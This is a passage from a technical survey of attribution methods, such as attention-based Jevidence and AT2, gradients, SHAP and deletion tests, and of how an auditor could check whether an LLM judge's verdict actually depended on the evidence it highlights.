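Cheng and colleagues' method, Jevidence, applies the same idea to decision models. It divides the document into passages, usually single sentences or table rows. For each head in the layers that can attend to the whole prompt, it records the attention each passage gets from the last position and the average attention it gets from the $K$ positions just before that. With $H$ heads, this gives $2H$ numbers per passage, which the method combines using learned coefficients. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model has 320 such heads, so the method learns 640 coefficients.

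The training targets are leave-one-out scores for the model's own answer, right or wrong, so training requires no human labels. The coefficients maximise the correlation between predicted and actual scores across the passages of each question. The training set has 44,747 questions and 379,405 passages, so computing the targets takes about 424,000 runs for each model, far more than AT2's original training used.

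Cheng and colleagues then tested something other than the training target. They took 3,279 questions from seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence. The documents included scientific abstracts, contracts, financial reports and government guidance. Their main measure was how often a method's top-ranked passage was one that people had marked. These are the percentages for four decision models from the Jeff family:

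| Method | Jeff-1.1-Large | Jeff-1.1-Medium | Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B | Jeff-1.1-Qwen-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jevidence | 90.3 | 89.4 | 85.1 | 88.8 |
| ContextCite, 128 subsets | 86.4 | 82.8 | 87.1 | 81.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 78.4 | 75.0 | 80.4 | 77.1 |
| AT2, adapted | 54.9 | 64.4 | 67.3 | 76.2 |
| Keyword search | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Attention from the last position | 15.6 | 21.7 | 23.5 | 64.9 |
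| Random order | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

On three of the four models, unweighted attention from the last position did worse than a keyword search that doesn't use the model. It clearly helps to learn which heads to rely on. On a wider set of 24 models, including ordinary language models prompted to choose an option, Jevidence beat leave-one-out on 20. The four exceptions were all ordinary Qwen3 models.

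Averaged over eight models, AT2 found marked evidence 46.8% of the time and Jevidence 85.4%. More than half of that 38.6-point gain (20.4 points) came from reading attention at the few positions before the last one instead of at the last position. A decision model computes its verdict at the last position, but attention there apparently gives much less information about which passages are relevant.

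The method can be very sensitive to $K$, the number of earlier positions. On financial reports, Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B ranked marked evidence first 69.3% of the time with $K = 8$ but 93.5% with $K = 7$. Cheng and colleagues had chosen 8 because it did best on a separate set of validation questions. An auditor could choose $K$ in the same reasonable way and not realise that it worked badly on the documents under audit.

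### Finding evidence that the verdict did not need

Jevidence finds marked evidence more often than leave-one-out scores do, even though it was trained to predict those scores. Cheng and colleagues explain the gap by sorting the questions by the effect of deleting marked passages. On questions where deleting a single marked passage lowered the probability of the model's answer by at least 0.05, Jevidence led leave-one-out by only 1.2 percentage points on Jeff-1.1-Large and 4.6 on Gemma-4-31B. On the remaining questions, it led by 20–30 points on the first model and 34–42 on the second.

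For many of the remaining questions, deleting all the marked passages together did not lower the probability by as much as 0.05. In some cases other passages contained the same evidence, and in others the model didn't need the document to answer. By the deletion test, these verdicts did not depend on the marked passages, so leave-one-out correctly gave those passages low scores. Jevidence often ranked a marked passage first anyway. The benchmark counts this as a success, but it would be a false pass if an auditor treated the ranking as proof of dependence.

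Cheng and colleagues also compared correct and wrong decisions. These are the percentages for five of their models:

| Model | Wrong decisions | Marked evidence first, correct decisions | Marked evidence first, wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B | 190 | 86.1 | 68.9 |
| Jeff-1.1-Qwen-4B | 352 | 90.2 | 77.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 578 | 89.9 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 456 | 78.6 | 73.9 |
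| Qwen3.5-4B | 722 | 74.5 | 71.3 |

Finding marked evidence at the top is therefore only a weak sign that the decision was right. It multiplies the odds of a correct decision by about 1.25 (86.1/68.9) for Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B and by about 1.06 for Gemma-4-12B.

The totals hide differences between tasks. On financial reports, which accounted for more than half of Qwen3.6-27B's wrong decisions, Jevidence ranked marked evidence first almost as often for wrong decisions (84.6%) as for correct ones (85.8%). On contracts, it did so for 91.7% of correct decisions but only 53.8% of wrong ones, though there were just 26 wrong decisions. The ranking may be a more useful warning sign for some tasks than for others.

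Despite these figures, the rankings may still accurately represent what the model used, because a model can rely on the right passage and misread it. Cheng and colleagues ran a clearer test with 550 questions about whether a proposed answer to a question on a financial report was correct. They tried three versions of the proposed answer: the true value, a wrong value calculated with a neighbouring number from the report, and the letter "x". The report and the marked evidence stayed the same. Jevidence found the evidence almost equally often in all three versions, while the success rate of leave-one-out fell by 60% or more in some cases. In the two models where they compared more methods, the attention-based ones were generally more stable than the deletion-based ones.

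A model can reject "x" as an answer without reading the report. It may also reject a wrong value when the relevant table row is missing, because nothing else in the report supports that value. In both cases, deleting the row would barely change the verdict, so leave-one-out scores would be small and their order mostly noise. This would explain why leave-one-out did so much worse, and it would mean that its scores correctly reflected a change in what the verdict depended on. Jevidence's rankings, by contrast, hardly changed.

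Cheng and colleagues' stated aim is to find evidence. This stability helps with that, because a human reviewer most needs to see the revenue figures when the judge has overlooked them. But a certificate must distinguish verdicts that relied on the figures from verdicts that didn't, and a ranking that is the same in both cases can't do that.

A high score on this benchmark is no evidence that a method shows what a verdict depended on. Locate, a tool from the AI company Perplexity, scores almost as high as Jevidence, although it runs separately from the decision and Jevidence reads attention from the decision run itself. Perplexity trained Locate on passages marked as correct, and what it highlights can't show what happened during the decision. On Perplexity's own 27-billion-parameter decision model, Locate ranked marked evidence first 90.9% of the time and Jevidence 91.3%.

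### How far AT2's results answer the objection

A defender of attention could fairly reply that this criticism applies to Jevidence's benchmark but not to AT2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2's scores predicted the measured effects of ablations well. This result shows that attention can contain information about dependence that averaging over heads obscures, and it is much better evidence than agreement with human marks.

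However, AT2's training and the LDS both use correlations, which ignore the overall size of the effects. Suppose deleting the revenue sentence changes one judge's output substantially and a second judge's output a thousandth as much, and every other deletion's effect differs between the judges by the same factor. The same attribution scores would correlate equally well with the effects in both judges. A ranking also always has a top passage, even if nothing in the document mattered. The top-$k$ drop does measure size, but it requires deleting the passages and rerunning the model.

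AT2 may also work less well on decision models than on the text generators that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested. For Jeff-1.1-Large, the passage ranked highest by ContextCite, which measures ablation effects directly, was one that people had marked in 86.4% of cases, compared with 54.9% for AT2. The two rates should have been much closer if AT2 had predicted the same effects accurately. Part of the gap probably arises because AT2's training hid individual tokens while ContextCite removed whole passages. Cheng and colleagues gained about 7 points on average by switching from random token ablations to single-passage deletions.

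The choice of measure can also make a method look better than it is. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that the top-$k$ drop and the LDS tend to favour methods built on the same kind of deletion. ContextCite had an LDS between 0.77 and 0.97 across three models and three datasets. They also measured the models' accuracy on a separate set of cybersecurity questions. The context improved Qwen3-32B's accuracy, and ContextCite's top passage alone recovered 57% of that improvement, but removing that passage from the full context lost only 7% of it.

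AT2 has a similar problem, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained and tested it on random ablations that hid about half of the text. An auditor of the summary judge wants to know what would happen if one figure in a complete document were different, and accurate predictions for documents missing that much text are only indirect evidence about that.

The LDS is also an average over many texts, so a score of 0.8 could mean that the method is fairly good on all of them, or excellent on most and useless on the rest. If the texts where it fails are mainly those where the judge ignored the relevant content, the average would look good even though the method missed the verdicts that an audit most needs to catch. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not set out to measure a false-pass rate and do not report one.

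### Validating the scores for a new evaluator

An auditor can't simply reuse coefficients fitted to one judge on another. AT2's PyPI page describes the method as learning to attribute a particular model's output, and offers ready-made coefficients for a few popular models. Cheng and colleagues also fitted each model separately, and the best $K$ ranged from 3 to 15. An unfitted sum of attention over the last four positions found marked evidence 76–87% of the time on Gemma models but 13–45% on Qwen models.

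Fine-tuning a judge may make its old coefficients unreliable too. Trinh and colleagues used questions with six passages each and fine-tuned three models on the source material for three of those passages. They compared how four attribution methods, including ContextCite, ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning. Agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings, and three of the methods generally gave lower scores after fine-tuning. They did not test AT2 or Jevidence.

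Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the fact. For an auditor, some of the change may be correct, because a judge that has memorised the company's revenue no longer needs the source sentence and its verdict may depend on that sentence less. The auditor should conclude that the passage is less necessary to this judge, not that it is irrelevant to the question.

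A judge that reads images as well as text may need different heads for each. In *MULTATTNATTRIB*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) used 90 labelled examples to choose eight heads for finding evidence in documents with pictures. In four vision-language models, many of the same heads responded to both kinds of evidence, but the best heads for images were in deeper layers than the best for text. Tran and colleagues replaced the evidence with content from another document and chose the heads whose attention there fell most. This worked better than choosing the heads that attended to the evidence most, since a head might do so because of the evidence's position. But the test measures a change in attention, so it doesn't show that the verdict depends on those heads.

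These methods can work on new documents. AT2's general-purpose coefficients transferred well, and Jevidence, trained on documents with a median of 4 passages, worked on documents with a median of 36. An auditor should still check that a method transfers, given the trouble with $K$ on financial reports.

A sensible check would start with several hundred of the judge's verdicts on the kind of document it will grade, made with the exact deployment prompt. The auditor would fit the coefficients on some of these verdicts, delete passages from the documents for the rest, and compare the predicted effects with the actual ones. One useful measure is the drop in probability from deleting the method's top passage, divided by the largest drop from deleting any single passage. Cheng and colleagues used this measure to choose $K$, but left out questions where no deletion lowered the probability by at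 least 0.05. An audit needs to include those cases, because a certificate should fail when no passage affected the verdict.

The auditor also needs a fixed threshold for passing a verdict, and a count of how often verdicts pass even though deleting all the marked content doesn't change them. If none of 300 randomly chosen verdicts that the deletion didn't change passed, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the false-pass rate under that deletion test was below about 1%. Finding 300 such verdicts might require testing thousands if most of the judge's verdicts depend on the marked content. The auditor would have to repeat the check whenever the vendor retrained the judge or changed its prompt.

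## Checking an attribution method on models whose reliance is known

A false-pass rate measured by deleting passages is only as trustworthy as the deletion test. For a more reliable check, an auditor can train a judge to rely on one chosen feature of the text, then test whether an attribution method finds that feature. The same test works for attention and its main alternatives, so it can also help an auditor choose between them.

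### The main alternatives to attention

Each of these methods gives token $i$ a score $s_i$ for its effect on an output $f(x)$, such as the logit for a rating of 2. The token enters the model as a vector $x_i$, called its embedding.

*Gradient times input* measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the embedding, and multiplies this by the embedding:

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i.$$

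A gradient-based score needs only one run of the model and one backward pass, but it can miss an effect that has levelled off. Suppose a judge's penalty for a discrepancy is $\min(u, 1)$, where $u$ is the strength of an internal signal that two figures disagree. If $u$ is 2, the judge applies the full penalty of 1. A tiny change in $u$ doesn't change the penalty, so the gradient and the score are both zero, even though the signal caused the penalty.

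*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over $m$ steps along a straight line from a baseline $b$, which stands for missing information, to the actual input:

$$s_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\Big(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\Big).$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives the full penalty of 1. With enough steps, the scores of all tokens add up to $f(x) - f(b)$. The scores depend on the baseline, which could be a vector of zeros or the embedding of an unknown-word marker.

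*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts from the output and passes it back through the network, dividing each unit's relevance $R_j$ among the units that feed into it. In its simplest form,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{h} a_{h} w_{hj}}\, R_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight connecting it to unit $j$. If a unit with relevance 6 received inputs of 2 and 1, they get 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

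LIME, the word-removal method that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, needs no access to the model's internals. Its scores are the coefficients of the linear formula that best fits the model's outputs on the altered texts:

$$\min_{s,\,c}\ \sum_z \omega(z)\Big(f(z) - c - \sum_i s_i z_i\Big)^2.$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if not, $c$ is a constant, and $\omega(z)$ gives more weight to versions close to the original.

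*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present, and $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens, then

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This is the change from adding token $i$, averaged over every order in which the tokens could be added. Suppose a sentence and a table both give the revenue, and either one is enough to lower the judge's score by 2 points. Leave-one-out gives each of them 0, because the other still lowers the score, while Shapley values give each of them 1 point of the reduction. But 36 passages have about 69 billion subsets, so people use approximations, most of which are called SHAP.

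Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind makes assumptions, and that users rarely see them. For Shapley values, the most consequential assumption is what it means for a token to be absent. The software can replace the token with a fixed substitute, or average over all the values the token might have had, given the rest of the text. The two options agree only if the tokens are statistically independent, which words in a document are not. If the source gives revenue as 4.2 million and also says that it rose 5% from 4.0 million, averaging would give "4.2" little credit because the rest of the text implies it, while a substitute could give it a lot. Neither result is wrong, but an auditor has to know which option the vendor's software used.

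Developers already apply such methods to evaluators. *Grad2Reward* (2026) computes gradient times input for the token in which an LLM judge states its decision. It turns the scores into positive shares with a softmax, then divides the judge's single reward among the tokens of the answer according to those shares. If the attribution is wrong, training rewards the wrong part of the answer.

### Removing the top-ranked tokens

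Researchers usually grade an attribution method by removing the tokens it ranks highest and measuring the effect. ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, uses two measures. If $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked tokens,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(T_k).$$

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency close to zero. Suppose the judge gives a score of 2 with probability 0.80, and that this probability falls to 0.30 without the revenue figures and to 0.70 with only those figures. Comprehensiveness is then 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.10. A deletion curve repeats the removal for increasing $k$, and a steeper fall in probability counts as better.

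*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) also reports *infidelity*, the average squared difference between the change in output predicted from the scores and the actual change after a random alteration. Unlike AT2's correlations, infidelity depends on the size of an effect.

Attention can do well on removal tests. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured the probability of the correct next token after keeping only the top-ranked tokens, subtracted the probability after removing those tokens, and combined the results over different numbers of tokens. Higher is better:

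| Method | Recalling facts | Answering from a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention, average | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Target propagation (their own method) | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

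Average attention came close to the best result on answering from a passage, the task most like checking a revenue figure. This is some of the better evidence for attention on a modern model. Rollout did much worse, perhaps partly because of attention sinks. On film reviews, removing the top-ranked tokens left the probability of the correct answer at about 80% or higher for every method except target propagation. This is probably because reviewers usually repeat their opinion.

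A removal test can also mark a correct explanation as wrong when the input repeats information. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that needs only one of two features. Whichever feature the test removes first seems useless because the model can still use the other. If a table further down repeated the revenue figure, the test would give a method no credit for correctly ranking the revenue sentence first.

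### Text the model never saw

A judge rarely receives a source document with a gap in the middle, and outside tests like those by Jantsch and colleagues, it never receives one with vectors of zeros in place of the revenue figure. If its score changes, the cause may be the missing figure or the unusual input.

One remedy is to replace tokens only with plausible alternatives. Shilpika and colleagues use the language model's own probabilities to estimate which tokens could have stood in a given position, then average over them:

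$$A_i = \ln \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with token } i \text{ unknown})}.$$

If the response has probability 0.80 given the actual prompt and 0.40 on average over the alternatives, the score is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A negative score means that other tokens would have made the response more likely. The method needs no baseline or other settings, but it has to consider every token in the vocabulary for every position. It also changes one token at a time, while a revenue figure may span several. Shilpika and colleagues tested it on only seven prompts.

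Another approach, used by the measures Soft-NS and Soft-NC, is to keep or remove each token at random, using its attribution score as the probability. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these measures favor methods that give high scores to every token. On film reviews, random scores did better than integrated gradients and last-layer attention on Soft-NS, the measure of sufficiency, because they left more of the review in the model's input. Random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 and got 0.089, and last-layer attention kept 17 and got 0.052.

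Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the text:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 keep an average of 1.19 words out of four. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which keep 1.9 words without changing the ranking.

With this correction, random scores came last on sufficiency in both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and no method was clearly best. But on comprehensiveness, averaged over five datasets, random scores did better than several established methods, including last-layer attention in one of the two models. Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about one half. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models needed that much context to do the task or whether the methods had put the most important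 words in the wrong order. Their correction still sets embeddings to zero, so the altered inputs may remain unfamiliar to the model.

One variant keeps the attention weights fixed at their original values while the tokens change. This suits a claim about what information moved through the model in one run. An auditor who wants to know how the judge would have scored a different document should let the weights change, because the judge would have computed new weights for that document.

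Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make familiarity part of the definition of faithfulness. In their account, an attribution is faithful only relative to a stated set of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$, and it must meet two conditions. The first is *agreement*: the change $\hat{\Delta}$ that the scores predict must be close to the change $\Delta$ that follows the intervention, so that

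$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi.$$

The other is *validity*, which requires that training prepared the model for the altered inputs. Madsen and colleagues argue that gradients fail on agreement because they measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, while people want to know the effect of removing a whole word. Deletion methods fail on validity if the model was never trained on text with gaps.

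Their solution is to train the model on text with gaps. Steerling-8B, from their company Guide Labs, learned by filling in masked tokens, so a mask is an ordinary input for it. They report that its benchmark results are within about 10% of the average for similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Earlier work did something similar during fine-tuning, so a vendor could probably prepare an existing judge for deletion tests without training a new one.

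This definition is the most useful one here for an auditor because it requires a vendor to state which changes the scores predict and how accurately. But scores that predict the effect of masking each passage separately may not predict the effect of masking several together, so the stated changes need to include changes to several passages at once.

### Agreement and randomisation

Attribution methods rarely agree much, so running several and trusting whatever they agree on is of limited use. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from one film review, where the word "eastwood" got the highest score from a gradient method, the lowest from both gradient times input and LIME, and a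 middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could not have confirmed it or ruled it out from these scores.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure agreement between attribution methods on five language tasks. Agreement averaged 0.27 among methods other than attention, and 0.17 between those methods and attention. For DistilBERT, a small transformer, the methods other than attention averaged only 0.11, so two of them put a pair of words in the same order about 55% of the time. Agreement was also lower on tasks that compare two texts, as the summary judge does, than on tasks with a single text.

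Low agreement between attribution methods does not show that most of them are wrong. Neely and colleagues ask which of two contradictory words is more important, and the same question has no good answer for "4.2" and "2.4". Two methods could rank the figures in opposite orders and both be reasonable.

High agreement between two methods doesn't prove that they are right, either. Integrated gradients and a SHAP variant built from it had a $\tau$ of 0.94 on film reviews with an LSTM, but this mostly reflects their similar calculations. Two methods can also share an error, such as favouring unusual words. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop grading methods by agreement. Their criticism applies to Jain and Wallace's correlations and to those Abnar and Zuidema reported for rollout. The criticism seems too harsh when one side of the comparison is the measured effect of removing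 words, because removal tests the model directly, despite the problems caused by giving it unfamiliar text.

A check that takes less work can rule a method out. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed randomising a model's weights or its training labels and seeing whether the explanation changes. If the explanation looks the same after the model has lost what it learned, it can't be showing what the model learned.

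Raw attention necessarily fails one version of this check, in which an auditor randomises only the final layer of a decision model. The verdicts become meaningless, but every attention weight stays the same because the model computes them all before that layer. Gradient maps would change, because they are calculated backwards from the verdict. Passing the check proves little, however, because a map could change completely when the model's weights are randomised and still highlight the wrong words in the intact model.

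### Planting a feature the model must use

To test whether a method highlights the right words, researchers must already know which words the model relies on. Planting a feature that perfectly predicts the label doesn't guarantee that the model will rely on it, because the model may find something else that works equally well. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier test in which the background of a photograph always indicated whether it showed a dog or a bird. They found that a model trained on those photographs could also do well from the animal alone, so an explanation that highlighted the animal was not necessarily wrong.

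They avoided this problem by reassigning labels. In their main image experiments, they gave bird photographs random labels, so nothing in the original image could predict the label. They then altered every photograph with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or changing the brightness of one region. A model that labels new photographs correctly must be using the alteration.

Of 100 models trained, 70 were more than 95% accurate. A correct explanation would put nearly all of its attribution on the region that the alteration could affect. SHAP, the best of five methods, put 69% there on average when the region covered 40% of the image. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a model can use either. In most cases, attribution to the region rose only slightly or erratically as a model became more accurate during training. SHAP also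 worked better on watermarks that were easier to see, but an auditor most needs help with cues that people overlook.

Zhou and colleagues tested attention on beer reviews, using an LSTM classifier like those in the 2019 dispute. They again assigned random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The classifier was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

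In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review indicated the label. When the informative articles were in the first half, they received an average of 15.9% of the attention across 11 training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. The model from the first run put almost all its attention on them, so anyone who looked only at that model would have concluded that attention reliably identified the informative articles.

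This failure probably arises partly because the LSTM mixes information between words, so the classifier can learn which article a review uses by attending to the words around it. Transformers mix information too, so the result is a reason for concern about them, but it doesn't establish how badly attention would do in a modern judge. The result also concerns only missed cues, while a certificate depends more on avoiding the opposite error, highlighting content that the model ignored.

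Zhou and colleagues tested *rationale models*, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. Unselected words therefore can't affect the classification directly, but selected words may go unused. When only half of the grammatical articles were informative, the models often selected uninformative ones as well. If an AI judge had this design, an auditor could see the revenue figure among the selected words even though it didn't affect the verdict.

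Bastings and colleagues planted cues that were closer to the shortcuts that text classifiers learn by themselves. They cite earlier work in which classifiers of film reviews largely ignored the text when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". They used three kinds of cue, made from new tokens that did not occur in the original data:

- a single token that determines the label;
- a token that determines the label only if another special token is also present;
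- two tokens whose order determines the label.

They added synthetic examples containing a cue to the ordinary training data, enlarging it by 20%, and trained one model on this mixture and another on the original data. On test examples where only the cue predicted the label, the models trained on the mixture were at least 99.7% accurate, while those trained on the original data were 50% accurate. These results confirm that the models trained on the mixture relied on the cue, and that the rest of the text was not enough to predict the label. They then measured what share of a method's top-ranked tokens belonged to the cue, and how far down the ranking one had to go to find all of it.

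Some of the most popular methods did badly even on simple cues, while one that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. Results also depended on the settings. Bastings and colleagues tried six versions of the plain gradient and eight of integrated gradients, which differed in details such as the baseline and whether the calculation started from probabilities or logits. An auditor who knows only that a vendor used "integrated gradients" therefore can't predict how well the method works.

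Tests on texts without the planted cue are harder to interpret. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) includes a negative film review in which one method's top token was "10", from "Rating: 4/10", with a score of 0.869. Under a strict count, this would be a false alarm because nobody had planted the token, but classifiers are known to rely on such ratings, so the method may have been right. An auditor therefore needs evidence that the model ignored the highlighted words before counting them as false alarms.

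Recent tests on large language models are often less strict about establishing what the model relies on. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) inserted "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of arithmetic problems and gave the problems to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They counted an original sentence as covered if its share of the attribution was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an even share. Five attribution methods covered only 15% to 58% of the original sentences on average.

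Part of the problem was that these methods left out the model's written reasoning. Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, traces influence from the answer back through each earlier step. Suppose 90% of the attribution for a judge's score goes to the sentence "the revenue figures disagree" in its own reasoning, and 10% goes to the scoring instructions. Of the attribution for that sentence, 60% goes to the source figure, 30% to the summary figure and 10% elsewhere. A direct attribution to the prompt would show only the instructions. CAGE gives the source figure 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% and the summary figure 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%.

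CAGE improved coverage by 40% on average, and it beat direct attribution in every deletion test in Walker and Ewetz's main results. But it discards negative influences, so it can't show that a figure lowered the score. The coverage test assumes that the model used every original sentence about equally, and they did not confirm this for each problem. If the model skipped a redundant sentence, a correct attribution would look incomplete.

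### A dry run on the summary judge

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before using any attribution method on a real model. This involves training models that must use known features and checking whether the method highlights those features. An auditor with access to the summary judge's parameters could fine-tune two copies of it on the same documents. The revenue figures match in half of the source-summary pairs, and each summary ends with one of two stock phrases, chosen at random. The *figure judge* learns to give a 5 if the figures match and a 1 if they don't. The *phrase judge* learns to give a 5 for one phrase and a 1 for the other.

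Using two phrases is better than adding or omitting one, because a judge could base its score on the phrase's absence, leaving the attribution method with no words to highlight. The matching figures are a demanding cue because neither figure determines the score by itself, as with the combined tokens in Bastings and colleagues' tests.

The auditor must then confirm what each copy uses. The figure judge should be almost perfectly accurate on new documents, and its score should reverse when the figure changes but not when the phrase does. The phrase judge's score should reverse when the phrase changes but not when the figure does. The number of test documents matters because a judge that guessed would get at least 15 out of 20 right about 2% of the time, but at least 150 out of 200 right less than once in a billion times.

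Next, the auditor runs the attribution check on both judges, using the same documents and a threshold fixed in advance. The hit rate is the share of the figure judge's verdicts for which the check indicates reliance on the figures. The false-alarm rate is the same share for the phrase judge. Because both judges read the same documents, a method that highlights figures just because they stand out will do so for both.

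Suppose the check passes 460 of 500 verdicts from the figure judge and 200 of 500 from the phrase judge. The hit rate is 92%, but the false-alarm rate is 40%, so the likelihood ratio is only 2.3.

Real judges usually rely on several things at once, so the auditor should also train copies that follow the figures in, say, 80% of documents and the phrase in the rest. The auditor should train each version several times, because attention varied so much between runs in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. If a method fails on these simple cases, the auditor has little reason to trust it on the real judge. Success is weaker evidence, because fine-tuning may have made the copies use the figures in an unusually simple way.

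An auditor who can't fine-tune a commercial judge could instead put the planted rule in its instructions, telling it to score only the figures or only the phrase. The auditor could then change the figures and the phrase separately to confirm that the judge obeys. If the interface returns only outputs, this would test methods that rerun the judge, such as LIME, but not methods that use gradients or attention. The error rates would apply to the judge under those instructions, and Lee's experiments with Clef-flash show how much an attribution can change when only the request changes.

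## Mathematical limits and guarantees for attributions

A dry run measures how often an attribution method fails on the copies of a judge that an auditor trained. Researchers have sometimes gone further by proving mathematically that a method must fail on some models, or by proving something about a particular verdict. But the proofs about verdicts cover much smaller models than an LLM judge, and many don't establish what an auditor wants to know.

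### Attributions that do no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the scores of all features add up to the difference between the model's output on the input $x$ and its average output on a baseline $\mu$, which may be a single input or a whole dataset:

$$\sum_j s_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \mu}[f(b)].$$

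When a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, a *linear* method gives each feature $j$ the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The problem is visible with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Compare three models:

- $f(x) = x$, a straight line from 0 to 1;
- $g(x) = \min(2x, 1)$, which reaches 1 at 0.5 and then stays flat;
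- $h(x) = 0.5 + |x - 0.5|$, which starts at 1, falls to 0.5 and climbs back to 1.

The outputs of $f$ and $g$ both rise by 1 between the baseline and the input, so any complete method scores the feature 1 in both. But lowering the input from 1 to 0.9 lowers $f$ to 0.9 and leaves $g$ at 1. The output of $h$ is the same at the baseline and the input, so the feature scores 0, although $h$ responds to the change from 1 to 0.9 exactly as $f$ does. Linearity extends the example to models with many features, because adding functions of other features doesn't change this feature's score.

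Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a sufficiently rich class of models contains, for any score and any behaviour near the input, a model with both. Suppose an auditor uses only the scores to decide whether a model responds to a feature in a specified way. Take the auditor's lowest hit rate on any model that does respond, and the highest false-alarm rate on any model that doesn't. The theorem states that

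$$\text{lowest hit rate} \le \text{highest false-alarm rate}.$$

Tossing a coin does equally well, since it gives 50% for both.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously near the input, though Bilodeau and colleagues state that a similar proof works for discrete features with more than a few values. The baseline must also extend beyond the neighbourhood the auditor is asking about. The model class must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

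This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the troublesome models, so it doesn't show that SHAP is useless on a particular judge. To see how attributions perform on trained models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions identified the features the output was sensitive to and showed whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. None of the networks processed text, so the size of the problem in LLM judges remains unknown.

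The gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes. In the example, the gradient at 1 is 1 for $f$ and 0 for $g$. But replacing "4.2" with "2.4" swaps one token's vector for another, and nothing guarantees that this change is small enough.

The theorem doesn't apply to raw attention because raw attention isn't complete. Its weights sum to 1 no matter how much the output changes. This doesn't count in attention's favour, since judges with identical attention weights can still respond differently to the revenue figure.

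*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) separately proves that no ranking of collinear features, which carry nearly the same information, can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" can't mean what it does in Bilodeau and colleagues' work, because ranks don't add up to an output. A revenue figure that appears in both a sentence and a table is likely to cause this problem.

### Querying the model directly

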